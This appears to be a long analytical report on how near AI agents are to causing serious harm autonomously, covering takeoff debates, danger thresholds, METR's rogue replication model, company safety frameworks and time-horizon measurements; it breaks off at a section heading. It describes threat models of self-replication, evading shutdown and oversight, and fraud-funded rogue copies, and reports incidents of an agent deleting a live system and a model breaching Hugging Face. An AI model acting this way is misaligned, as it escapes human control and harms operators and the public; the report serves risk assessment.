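# How close AI agents are to causing serious harm on their own, and why the speed of progress matters without an intelligence explosion

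## The claim that fast, steady progress is enough for danger

An AI agent is an AI model that takes many actions in a row with software tools, with little or no human direction between them. Some researchers argue that present agents are not far from being able to carry out long, harmful projects alone, such as breaking into a series of computer networks or running copies of themselves on other people's machines without permission. They think a few more years of progress at the ordinary pace could be enough. Older warnings about AI usually depended on runaway self-improvement, in which machines design better machines until people can no longer follow what is happening. The newer argument does not depend on this, so someone who finds runaway self-improvement absurd may still accept every premise, though the premises have weak points.

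### What agents can do and what they tend to do

An agent uses the same kind of model as a chatbot, one that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into action. A person writes a goal, and the software passes it to the model with a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). The model writes an instruction, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or a limit on time or cost stops it. An agent repairing a faulty program may repeat the loop a few hundred times as it reads files, changes lines, runs the program and reads the error messages. The person doesn't need to look at any of it. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how models behave when they have access to dangerous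 tools, similarly describes agents as systems that make decisions and act on them, typically with no intervention from the user during the task.

Capability, which is what an AI agent can do when it tries, is easily confused with propensity, which is what it tends to do when it is able to. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a biological weapon but refrains. Capability and propensity need different tests. A researcher can measure hacking skill by telling an agent to break into a practice network and counting the successes, but this doesn't show whether the agent would break into anything unasked. *PropensityBench* tests propensity by giving agents a task and tools that only simulate a dangerous capability, then sending messages that increase the pressure while the task remains unfinished.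 Because the tools supply the capability, the result reflects what the model chooses to do with it.

Losing control of an AI system means that people can no longer reliably correct it or shut it down. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, holds that this requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add opportunity, since a capable and badly disposed system can do little without access to anything that matters. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on deceptive AI, grants that capability alone creates some risk but puts it in a different order of magnitude, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That seems right, as far as it goes, but a compliant model will also obey a person who wants to cause damage, and nobody can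 recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) after its release.

If the argument about fast progress is sound, it shows what agents will soon be able to do, but not how often they would do it.

### The four premises

Its proponents do not all put it the same way, but the argument comes down to this:

1. At some level of autonomous ability, the danger threshold, an agent could cause a stated serious harm without human help.
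2. Present agents are within a modest multiple of that level.
3. The ability of the best agents grows by a roughly steady multiple every year.
4. Defences do not improve fast enough to keep the harm out of reach.

A little algebra shows how the conclusion follows. Suppose that one number, A, measures the ability of the best present agents, that T is the danger threshold on the same scale, and that ability grows by a factor g each year. Agents reach the threshold after t years, where A × g^t = T, so that

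t = log(T/A) / log(g).

To use invented numbers, if the threshold is 16 times agents' present ability and their ability doubles every year, they will reach it in four years, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If the threshold is really 64 times present ability, they will reach it in six years, so a fourfold mistake about the threshold changes the date by only two years. Mistakes about the growth rate matter more. If the threshold is 16 times present ability but ability grows by 25% a year, reaching it takes over twelve years. The calculation assumes only steady growth, without a sudden jump or a machine that improves itself.

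Better defences, such as more secure networks, raise the threshold of ability an agent needs to do the same damage. If they raise it by a factor d each year, log(g) in the formula becomes log(g/d). If ability doubles yearly and defences raise the threshold by 50% each year, the original four years become nearly ten. If defences also double the threshold yearly, agents never reach it. The argument therefore depends as much on the claim about defences as on the claim about growth, although the claim about defences tends to get less attention.

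The algebra also rests on the unstated assumption that one number can represent ability. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", with systems excelling at some hard tasks and failing at easier ones. A harmful project needs several skills, and an agent that is far above the threshold in programming may still fail at something mundane, such as recovering from its own basic errors in a long task. The relevant distance is therefore how far the agent is from the threshold in the weakest of the skills the project requires.

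### Which premise each critic denies

Some critics doubt that intelligence alone, however great, is enough to cause the worst harms. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that disruptive innovation depends on real-world experiments, which take time that no amount of intelligence can remove. If a project takes ten months, six of them spent waiting for cultures to grow or materials to age, even an infinitely fast thinker would need six months. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which an AI invents a decisive new weapon over a weekend. It has much less force against harms that use known methods, most obviously hacking, where experiments run on computers and many finish in seconds.

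The strength of the objection therefore depends on the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw the same distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that it could cause extinction, and that the stronger claim needs its own account of why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. The premise about a threshold is easy to accept for a costly computer intrusion but hard to establish for human extinction, so anyone who uses the argument should say which harm they mean.

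Other critics accept that a threshold exists but doubt that present agents are near it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a structured review of the available tests, scored loss-of-control scenarios as only weakly plausible on the evidence so far. The review attributes the low score to immature testing and explicitly does not conclude that the risk is low, so it supports these critics less than the score suggests. It also weakens confident claims that agents are either close to the threshold or far from it.

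Not everyone expects steady growth. Bengio and colleagues consider three paths plausible between now and 2030: progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short; it could continue at its recent pace; or it could accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. People who expect a plateau reject the argument's conclusion along with its premise of steady growth, while people who expect acceleration reject only the premise and end up more worried.

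Sienicki and Sienicki frame the disagreement about defences as the difference between AI's consequential capabilities and society's capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt AI. This difference widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if the growth is perfectly smooth. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale, that a widening difference may still leave an adequate margin, and that a constant one may have been unsafe from the start. Optimists and pessimists can both use these cautions, which shift the dispute towards which particular safeguards an agent would have to get past, and how long people need to strengthen them compared with the interval between one consequential advance in AI and the next.

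### Jumps, steep climbs and explosions

Three ideas about the shape of AI progress get mixed up in this debate.

A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above what the earlier trend predicted. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run future of AI, concludes that such large jumps are rare in the history of technology, then considers reasons why AI might be an exception. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. One reason is that humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways despite the small evolutionary distance between them, so perhaps a small change in a mind can enormously change what it achieves. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to this argument in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". Christiano argued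 that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their usefulness at building technology, whereas developers do select AI systems for usefulness, and that progress tends to be smoother when people are directly trying to improve something.

Progress can be fast without any sudden jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, compares such progress to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous. Davidson's model estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

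The vocabulary makes this idea hard to keep in mind. "Takeoff" is the usual word for AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for a passage of decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's essay defined "slow" differently, as a takeoff in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has lately grown at about 3% a year, a rate that takes over two decades to double output. So a "slow" takeoff in this sense includes a period of growth about six times faster than today's, followed, perhaps quite soon, by even faster growth. Christiano expected the world to have only a few years to react, and thought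 it could easily fail to use them well.

A comment under the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently Christiano's, gives a simple model in which the border between a "slow" and a "fast" takeoff is at about a tripling of AI output each year. Human output stays at 1, and AI output adds to it. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from 1/81 to 1, taking the total from about 1.01 to 2. That is just short of a doubling, and ordinary human growth makes up the difference. The takeoff is therefore "slow" if AI output grows a little less than this each year, and "fast" if it grows noticeably more. In the same comment, the commenter raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by the 2018 definition, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of the probability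 on cases close to the border. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that readers predictably take "slow" to mean more time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The complaint is fair, because a smooth takeoff could well arrive earlier, since AI would be contributing to AI development throughout.

An intelligence explosion is progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves AI. The idea goes back to Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The passage, reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which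 could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit that condition, but an article on Gizmodo includes it.

Any of these can happen without the others. A human researcher could cause a discontinuity with one lucky discovery, without any feedback from AI. An explosion could begin gradually and follow a smooth curve throughout. The four premises assume growth by the same multiple every year, which is neither a discontinuity nor an explosion because the multiple never rises.

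### Danger without an explosion

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) replied to sceptics who saw little to worry about because an intelligence explosion sounded like science fiction. Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, thought an explosion relatively likely but would have expected general AI to threaten human existence even if an explosion were known to be impossible. Krakovna argued that companies, governments and researchers have reasons to build the most powerful AI they can as quickly as they can, and that they are unlikely to have to stop at human-level intelligence. A sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would benefit from getting more computers and staying in operation. Goals are hard to specify, and a system can meet one as written while producing results that nobody wanted. Even a system that understood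 human values perfectly need not adopt them, much as people understand the "goals" of evolution and still eat sugar for the reward alone. A general AI with internet access could also break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, after which shutting it down might be impossible.

Most of these points concern propensity, and in 2015 they were predictions about systems that did not exist. The point about copying concerns capability, and people can now test it on real agents. Krakovna also answered the objection that, without an intelligence explosion, progress would be slow enough for people to stay in charge. She argued that governments and academia change slowly and might not keep up even with an AI that took years to reach or pass the human level.

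AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, added that an AI could become good enough at gaining power to overpower people before it becomes good enough at AI research to set off an explosion. But the essay also gives reasons to think that the route without an explosion is less dangerous. The AI's advantage over people would be smaller, so an attempt to seize power would be more likely to fail, and containment, which is probably hopeless after an explosion, might work. People would also have a better chance of seeing the danger coming. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, similarly thought a takeover without any step change was possible but less likely.

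Daniel Kokotajlo argued in reply, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a country thirty years ahead of all others during the industrial revolution could have taken over the world. If AI makes history run ten times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and at a hundred times faster, about four months would be. Nobody has to leap ahead for this, because the same lead in time is worth more when progress is faster. It is still unclear whether any company, country or AI could get and keep such a lead, and no one did during the industrial revolution.

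### The order of the steps

So the argument is valid, and its worth depends on quantities that people can at least try to measure. This report starts with a danger threshold, because we can't judge how close agents are to danger without one. It then turns to measurements of present agents, chiefly their time horizon (the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an agent completes with a stated probability). Because test scores can overstate agents' abilities, it compares them with real work. It next examines how agents perform at the harmful tasks themselves, using direct tests of hacking and self-replication, then the record of incidents and the companies' own risk assessments. From the threshold and the corrected measurement, it estimates the time left at the present rate of improvement, then checks how far the estimate changes if AI does or does not speed up AI research.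 Obstacles and defences come last, because how much they matter depends on how much time there is to build them.

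## Deciding what an agent must be able to do to count as dangerous

How far present agents are from being dangerous depends on which harmful project they would have to complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best agents can finish tasks that take a human expert 16 hours, and that this length doubles every six months. They could already complete a harmful project as hard as an 8-hour task. They would be able to complete one as hard as a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work, in 20 months, and one as hard as a 10,000-hour task, about five years of work, in a little more than four and a half years. People who disagree about whether the gap is small or large may disagree only about which project they have in mind.

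In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not sustain the autonomous operation that a loss of control would require. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments (sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission), though not highly robust ones. The two findings are compatible because starting a few hidden agents that a company can switch off takes far less capability than sustaining a system that nobody can.

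### Five thresholds

A threshold also needs a stated harm. In the table, "serious harm" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. This definition comes from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces it. The law includes cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. The table lists the thresholds roughly from least to most demanding.

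| Threshold | What the agent does | Abilities it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed damage | Causes serious harm after a person gives it a target | Finding and exploiting security flaws; carrying a plan through many steps; recovering from its own errors |
| Small rogue deployment | Runs inside an organisation without anyone's knowledge or permission | Starting further agents; finding passwords and spare computing power; keeping its activity out of logs and reviews |
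| Self-supporting replication | Copies itself to outside machines and pays for them | Getting hold of a model's parameters; obtaining computers; installing working copies; earning or stealing money |
| Surviving a shutdown effort | Keeps running while companies and governments hunt for it | Hiding; spreading over many unconnected hosts; replacing lost copies quickly; adapting to new countermeasures |
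| Control of major institutions | Directs a government, an army or a large company against people's will | Long-term strategy; sustained deception and persuasion; coordinating many copies; securing the help of people who run physical systems |

Aimed damage doesn't require the agent to have a bad propensity, because a person supplies the aim. The evidence is also furthest along for this kind of damage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. Causing a billion dollars of damage also depends on the target and on how quickly its owners respond. But Astra has most of the abilities in the table's first row, so the remaining gap there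 is small, if there is one.

The ladder is not a strict sequence. An agent could do great harm inside an institution without ever copying itself, and people might hand it the power it needs. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe "institutional compromise", in which an organisation deploys an agent legitimately and the agent pursues its task beyond the limits its operators intended. They argue that agents already have the abilities this requires. In their example, an Amazon Web Services coding agent was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. They also warn that as an agent proves useful, operators check its work less critically and gradually give it decisions they never meant to give. An outage is very far from control of an institution,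 but the case is a reason to consider what an agent has permission to do as well as how capable it is.

### METR's rogue replication model

Researchers have studied the intermediate thresholds in the most detail. In July 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation". As *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes it, the agent would make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, use it to get more computing power, copy itself and adapt to whatever it encountered. METR did not require the agent to steal its own parameters from its developer. The 2025 paper instead tests whether an AI system can copy itself onto another machine and run there. An agent can pass that test without earning any money, so a headline about self-replication may refer to a much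 lower threshold than METR's.

METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which examines whether such agents could become numerous. In its scenario, a developer publishes a capable model's parameters, or somebody steals or leaks them. Some copies then begin operating outside anyone's control, perhaps because a person tells them to. They earn money and spend it on computers to run more copies. To avoid shutdown, they spread across many small, hidden groups of computers, so that discovering one group doesn't expose the others. Eventually there are enough agents to do damage that a few could not.

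METR found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents reaching a population equivalent to thousands or even millions of human workers. The agents seemed able to get money. Capturing 5% of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They would struggle to buy the best data-centre chips because they are not a legitimate company, but they could get gaming graphics cards through shell companies or paid human helpers. METR also expected the authorities to have trouble shutting down a hidden and scattered population.

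The number of copies grows only if each copy earns more than it costs to run. Suppose a copy costs $50 a day and earns $60. The income from 100 copies then pays for 120 the next day, and the population doubles about every four days. If a copy earns only $45, the population dies out. Growth also stops when the agents run out of people to defraud. An income of $300 million a year supports about 16,000 copies at $50 a day each, or about 160,000 at $5. An agent's ability to replicate therefore depends on the price of computing as well as on its skill. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says that a capable system could make replication easier by switching to a smaller model or by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

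The part of the model that I would trust least, if forced to pick, is hidden growth.

Every extra fraud or purchase leaves traces, and investigators may find it easier to stop a suspicious buyer of computers than to stop a fraud.

METR nevertheless decided not to prioritize rogue replication. It kept watching for some of the abilities involved, especially acquiring resources and evading shutdown, because they could make other dangers worse. The decision was about where to spend effort and did not invalidate the analysis. There is a good case for that decision, because the scenario begins with a powerful model's parameters already outside its developer's control, and at that point criminals can use the model against victims themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* likewise distinguishes replicating agents that people release deliberately from agents that replicate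 on their own initiative, and holds that the latter face additional barriers.

### The conditions for losing control

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a loss of control: capability, propensity and opportunity. They focus on cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. On the ladder, an agent that could cause such a case must at least be able to survive an attempt to shut it down.

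They list seven relevant capabilities:

- acting and planning autonomously
- deception
- inferring what people believe and want
- situational awareness, such as recognising a test
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- autonomous replication and adaptation

Experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities an AI system would need to be dangerous, or at what level. An agent's opportunity to cause harm depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources it can reach, and what it is authorised to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to replicate itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

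In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents fell short. Agents consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could not dependably pass the identity checks required to rent a cloud computer. In one laboratory study, a model had copied what researchers presented as its own code and parameters to a new server, but Bengio and colleagues considered the gap between such demonstrations and robust persistence large. A loss of control would also require an agent to use several of these abilities in sequence, over a long period and outside a laboratory.

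This was a fair reading of the evidence, though some of it was old. The replication results in the report came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly a year old by then, and GPT-4o, which was even older. According to the report, the length of task agents can complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, it more than triples in a year. The judgment therefore describes the agents of 2025 better than those of December 2026. It also concerns a high threshold, so it is weak evidence against the possibility of a small rogue deployment.

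### How companies have drawn the line

AI companies publish safety frameworks that define which model abilities would require them to add safeguards or stop. The first frameworks treated autonomy as a danger in its own right. OpenAI's original framework, which dates mostly to December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" alongside cybersecurity, weapons and persuasion. The August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and listed autonomous replication among the threats they covered.

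By December 2025 there were twelve frameworks, and METR listed autonomous replication among the threats that only some of them evaluate. Magic, a company that builds coding models, had kept the clearest version of this threshold. A model meets it if, given its own parameters and a prompt to do so, it could maintain itself through cybercrime and use the proceeds to create "arbitrarily many replicas of itself". This almost matches self-supporting replication on the ladder, except that the model doesn't have to steal its parameters.

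OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* instead moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication into "research categories", for risks that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. These categories call for further study but lack the thresholds that trigger safeguards in tracked categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is doomed to fail, especially for autonomous replication. The objection is reasonable, although a company can hardly test for a threat that nobody has described.

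Other companies replaced replication with different measures:

- **Microsoft** sets its "high" level of autonomy at several days' worth of general human work, including the correction of complex errors, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level. This comes closest to something that a test could measure.
- **Google DeepMind** asks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" its significantly undermining human control. A higher level applies when even monitoring the model's written reasoning would not settle the matter.
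- **xAI** accepts a model for release if it is dishonest less than half the time on a particular honesty test. That is a limit on propensity, and a lax one, and it gives no information about what the model could do.

The words "cannot rule out" shift the burden of proof. Poor tests can cause a model to cross DeepMind's threshold, but may keep it from crossing one that requires a demonstration. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, takes a similar approach. It says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. It also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not exclude the possibility.

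That document also restores loss of control as a category, with three tiers. In the lowest tier, a model completes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. In the middle tier, it has roughly the impact of an expert working on sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. In the highest tier, it outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and defeats monitoring. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the part about AI improving itself.

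Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies less on a single threshold. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes several claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also revises Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The industry has shifted its attention from whether a model could survive alone to whether it could escape monitoring or accelerate AI development. These questions may well be more urgent, but the change makes it hard to track one threshold across several years of models.

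### Bars that are too high and bars that move

The first large-scale dangers may come from AI systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. People often set the bar at general human-level intelligence, but Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that nobody agrees on what would count as general intelligence, and that the idea feels distant enough to ignore. The article treats loss of control as an exception that does depend on general intelligence. That is doubtful for the lower thresholds, because an agent that supports itself through email fraud needs to write software, deceive people and manage money, but doesn't need to be good at teaching or medicine.

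One of OpenAI's examples for its highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures", yet the tier's description also requires the model to outperform the best human experts in most complex projects. A model could plausibly do the first long before the second. Those who favour a high bar can reasonably reply that long projects present so many kinds of obstacle that only a broadly competent agent will finish them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports an estimate that autonomous replication requires the ability to complete tasks lasting weeks. Even so, any particular project has a finite list of obstacles, and it is better to test an agent on those than on general intelligence.

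The other common mistake is to change the threshold for danger after each result. When an agent passes a test, sceptics raise the threshold by saying the test never mattered. Alarmed people lower it when they treat copying a file between two laboratory machines as escape.

Companies face the same temptation to move the threshold. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in July 2026. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that experts thought the models involved may have entered a risk category for which OpenAI's policies prescribed drastic action. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI thought its framework poorly suited the systems it was now building. However, OpenAI had also paused work on Astra,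 and two weeks later it rated the model Critical under the existing threshold. The next threshold is a fairer worry than this one, because OpenAI will write it already knowing how its models perform.

Companies will sometimes have to revise their danger thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add another. Adding a tier does no harm if the company sets the new threshold before testing, keeps the old one on record and says plainly when a model has crossed it.

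### A worked example: self-supporting replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, adapted fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method, to autonomous replication. Engineers normally start from a failure, such as an explosion, and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. The institute started from successful replication and worked backwards to four abilities: obtaining the model's parameters, obtaining resources, replicating onto computers, and persisting there. The table pairs each ability with the kind of evidence that would show whether a model has it.

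| Requirement | Evidence that it is met | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the parameters | The agent copies them out of a realistically defended network | It copies a file that the testers left unprotected |
| Obtain money and computers | Over several weeks it earns more than its copies cost, and gets past real identity checks | It makes one sale, or writes a convincing business plan |
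| Install working copies | A copy starts on an unfamiliar machine, resumes the task and makes a further copy | The files arrive but nobody checks whether they run |
| Persist | Copies survive crashes, unpaid bills and routine abuse checks for weeks | A copy is still running when a one-hour test ends |
| Do all of this in one run | The agent goes from start to finish without human help | Different agents each pass one part |

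Some requirements do not apply to every agent. An agent built on an open-weight model does not need to steal the model's parameters, because they are already public. An agent could also rent access to a model that a company runs, although the company could then cut it off.

The last row is there because an agent that can do each part may still fail at the whole. If an agent succeeds at each of the four abilities 80% of the time, and the chances are independent, it completes the chain in only 41% of attempts. But low reliability is less reassuring when an agent can make many attempts. An agent that completes the chain one time in twenty has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries. A usable threshold must therefore state a success rate and a number of attempts, for instance "at least one run in twenty produces copies that cover their own costs for 30 days".

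No responsible laboratory would run that test on the open internet, with real victims and copies of the agent that it might not be able to shut down. Testers have to use simulated banks, shops and cloud companies, and infer from these partial tests what would happen in the real world. A simulation may be easier than the real world because its identity checks are crude, or harder because it omits the careless customers and forgotten servers that an agent could exploit.

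## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

A test of replication or hacking measures progress towards one kind of harm. To judge how fast agents are improving in general, researchers need a scale that stays the same while the models change. The best known is METR's time horizon, which measures ability by the length of task an agent can finish. In the formula t = log(T/A) / log(g), the horizon can stand in for A, current agents' ability, and its yearly growth can stand in for g. Both numbers come from a fairly simple calculation, and most of their weaknesses come from a particular step in it.

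### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR begins by choosing tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it released in January 2026, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from less than a minute to about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a long task has to be one coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a thousand separate one-hour tasks, because many people could work on them in parallel.

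Next, METR pays human experts to attempt the tasks and times them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says METR finds these experts mainly through its staff's professional networks. They must have either a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and must pass a qualifying task. They average about five years of experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Around four people typically attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If three experts finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Unsuccessful attempts are left out, so a fourth expert who gives up after eight hours doesn't change the figure.

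METR then connects a model to software that gives it tools and adjusts that software on a small set of practice tasks. It runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, about a thousand runs in total, with limits on time and the amount of text. Including repairs and checks, the process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version as

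log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the agent's probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and α and β are two numbers that METR fits separately for each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Every doubling of the task's length lowers it by β, so a large β means that the agent's success falls away steeply as tasks get longer. At 50% success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, which gives a 50% horizon of 2^(α/β). At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

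Here is a small example with invented data, in which an agent makes ten runs at each of four lengths.

| Human time | Successes in 10 runs (invented) | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 9% |

With t in hours, α and β are both about 0.76 in the best fit. The 50% horizon is then 2¹, or two hours, although the agent never attempted a two-hour task. The 80% horizon is about 34 minutes.

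To get a growth rate, METR repeats this for many models, plots the logarithms of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line. If the best model has a horizon of two hours and the best model a year later has a horizon of 16 hours, the horizon has doubled three times in twelve months, so the doubling time is four months.

### The estimates so far

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025, testing models released since 2019 on 170 tasks. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date).

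The January 2026 revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and METR used it to re-estimate 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 hardly moved. The doubling time for recent models got shorter, partly because early versions of GPT-4 scored lower on the new tasks (by 35% and 57%) while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A change of about a third in the task list therefore made recent progress look noticeably faster, even though the models were the same.

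METR researchers published the next revision on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. The new doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes the figure from The Information, a technology news site.

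| Task suite | Models counted | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 | Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
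| November 2026 update | Recent models | About 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

The November figure lies between the two recent rates from January, so it isn't evidence that growth sped up or slowed down during 2026. It is evidence against using the old seven-month figure to describe current growth. At the November rate, the horizon grows tenfold in one year, compared with nearly two years at the old rate of 3.6 times a year.

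The horizons have much wider intervals than the doubling times. The estimates below come from Time Horizon 1.1, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra reported in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (earliest version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
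| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR has since corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, so January's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

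The newest models are past that limit. Faisal's article, again citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. That figure is rough, but it fits the earlier measurements. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 40 hours takes 1.7 doublings. At the November rate, that would take a little over six months, until late summer. Forecasts have become outdated quickly. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative.

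### Few long tasks, and many guessed times

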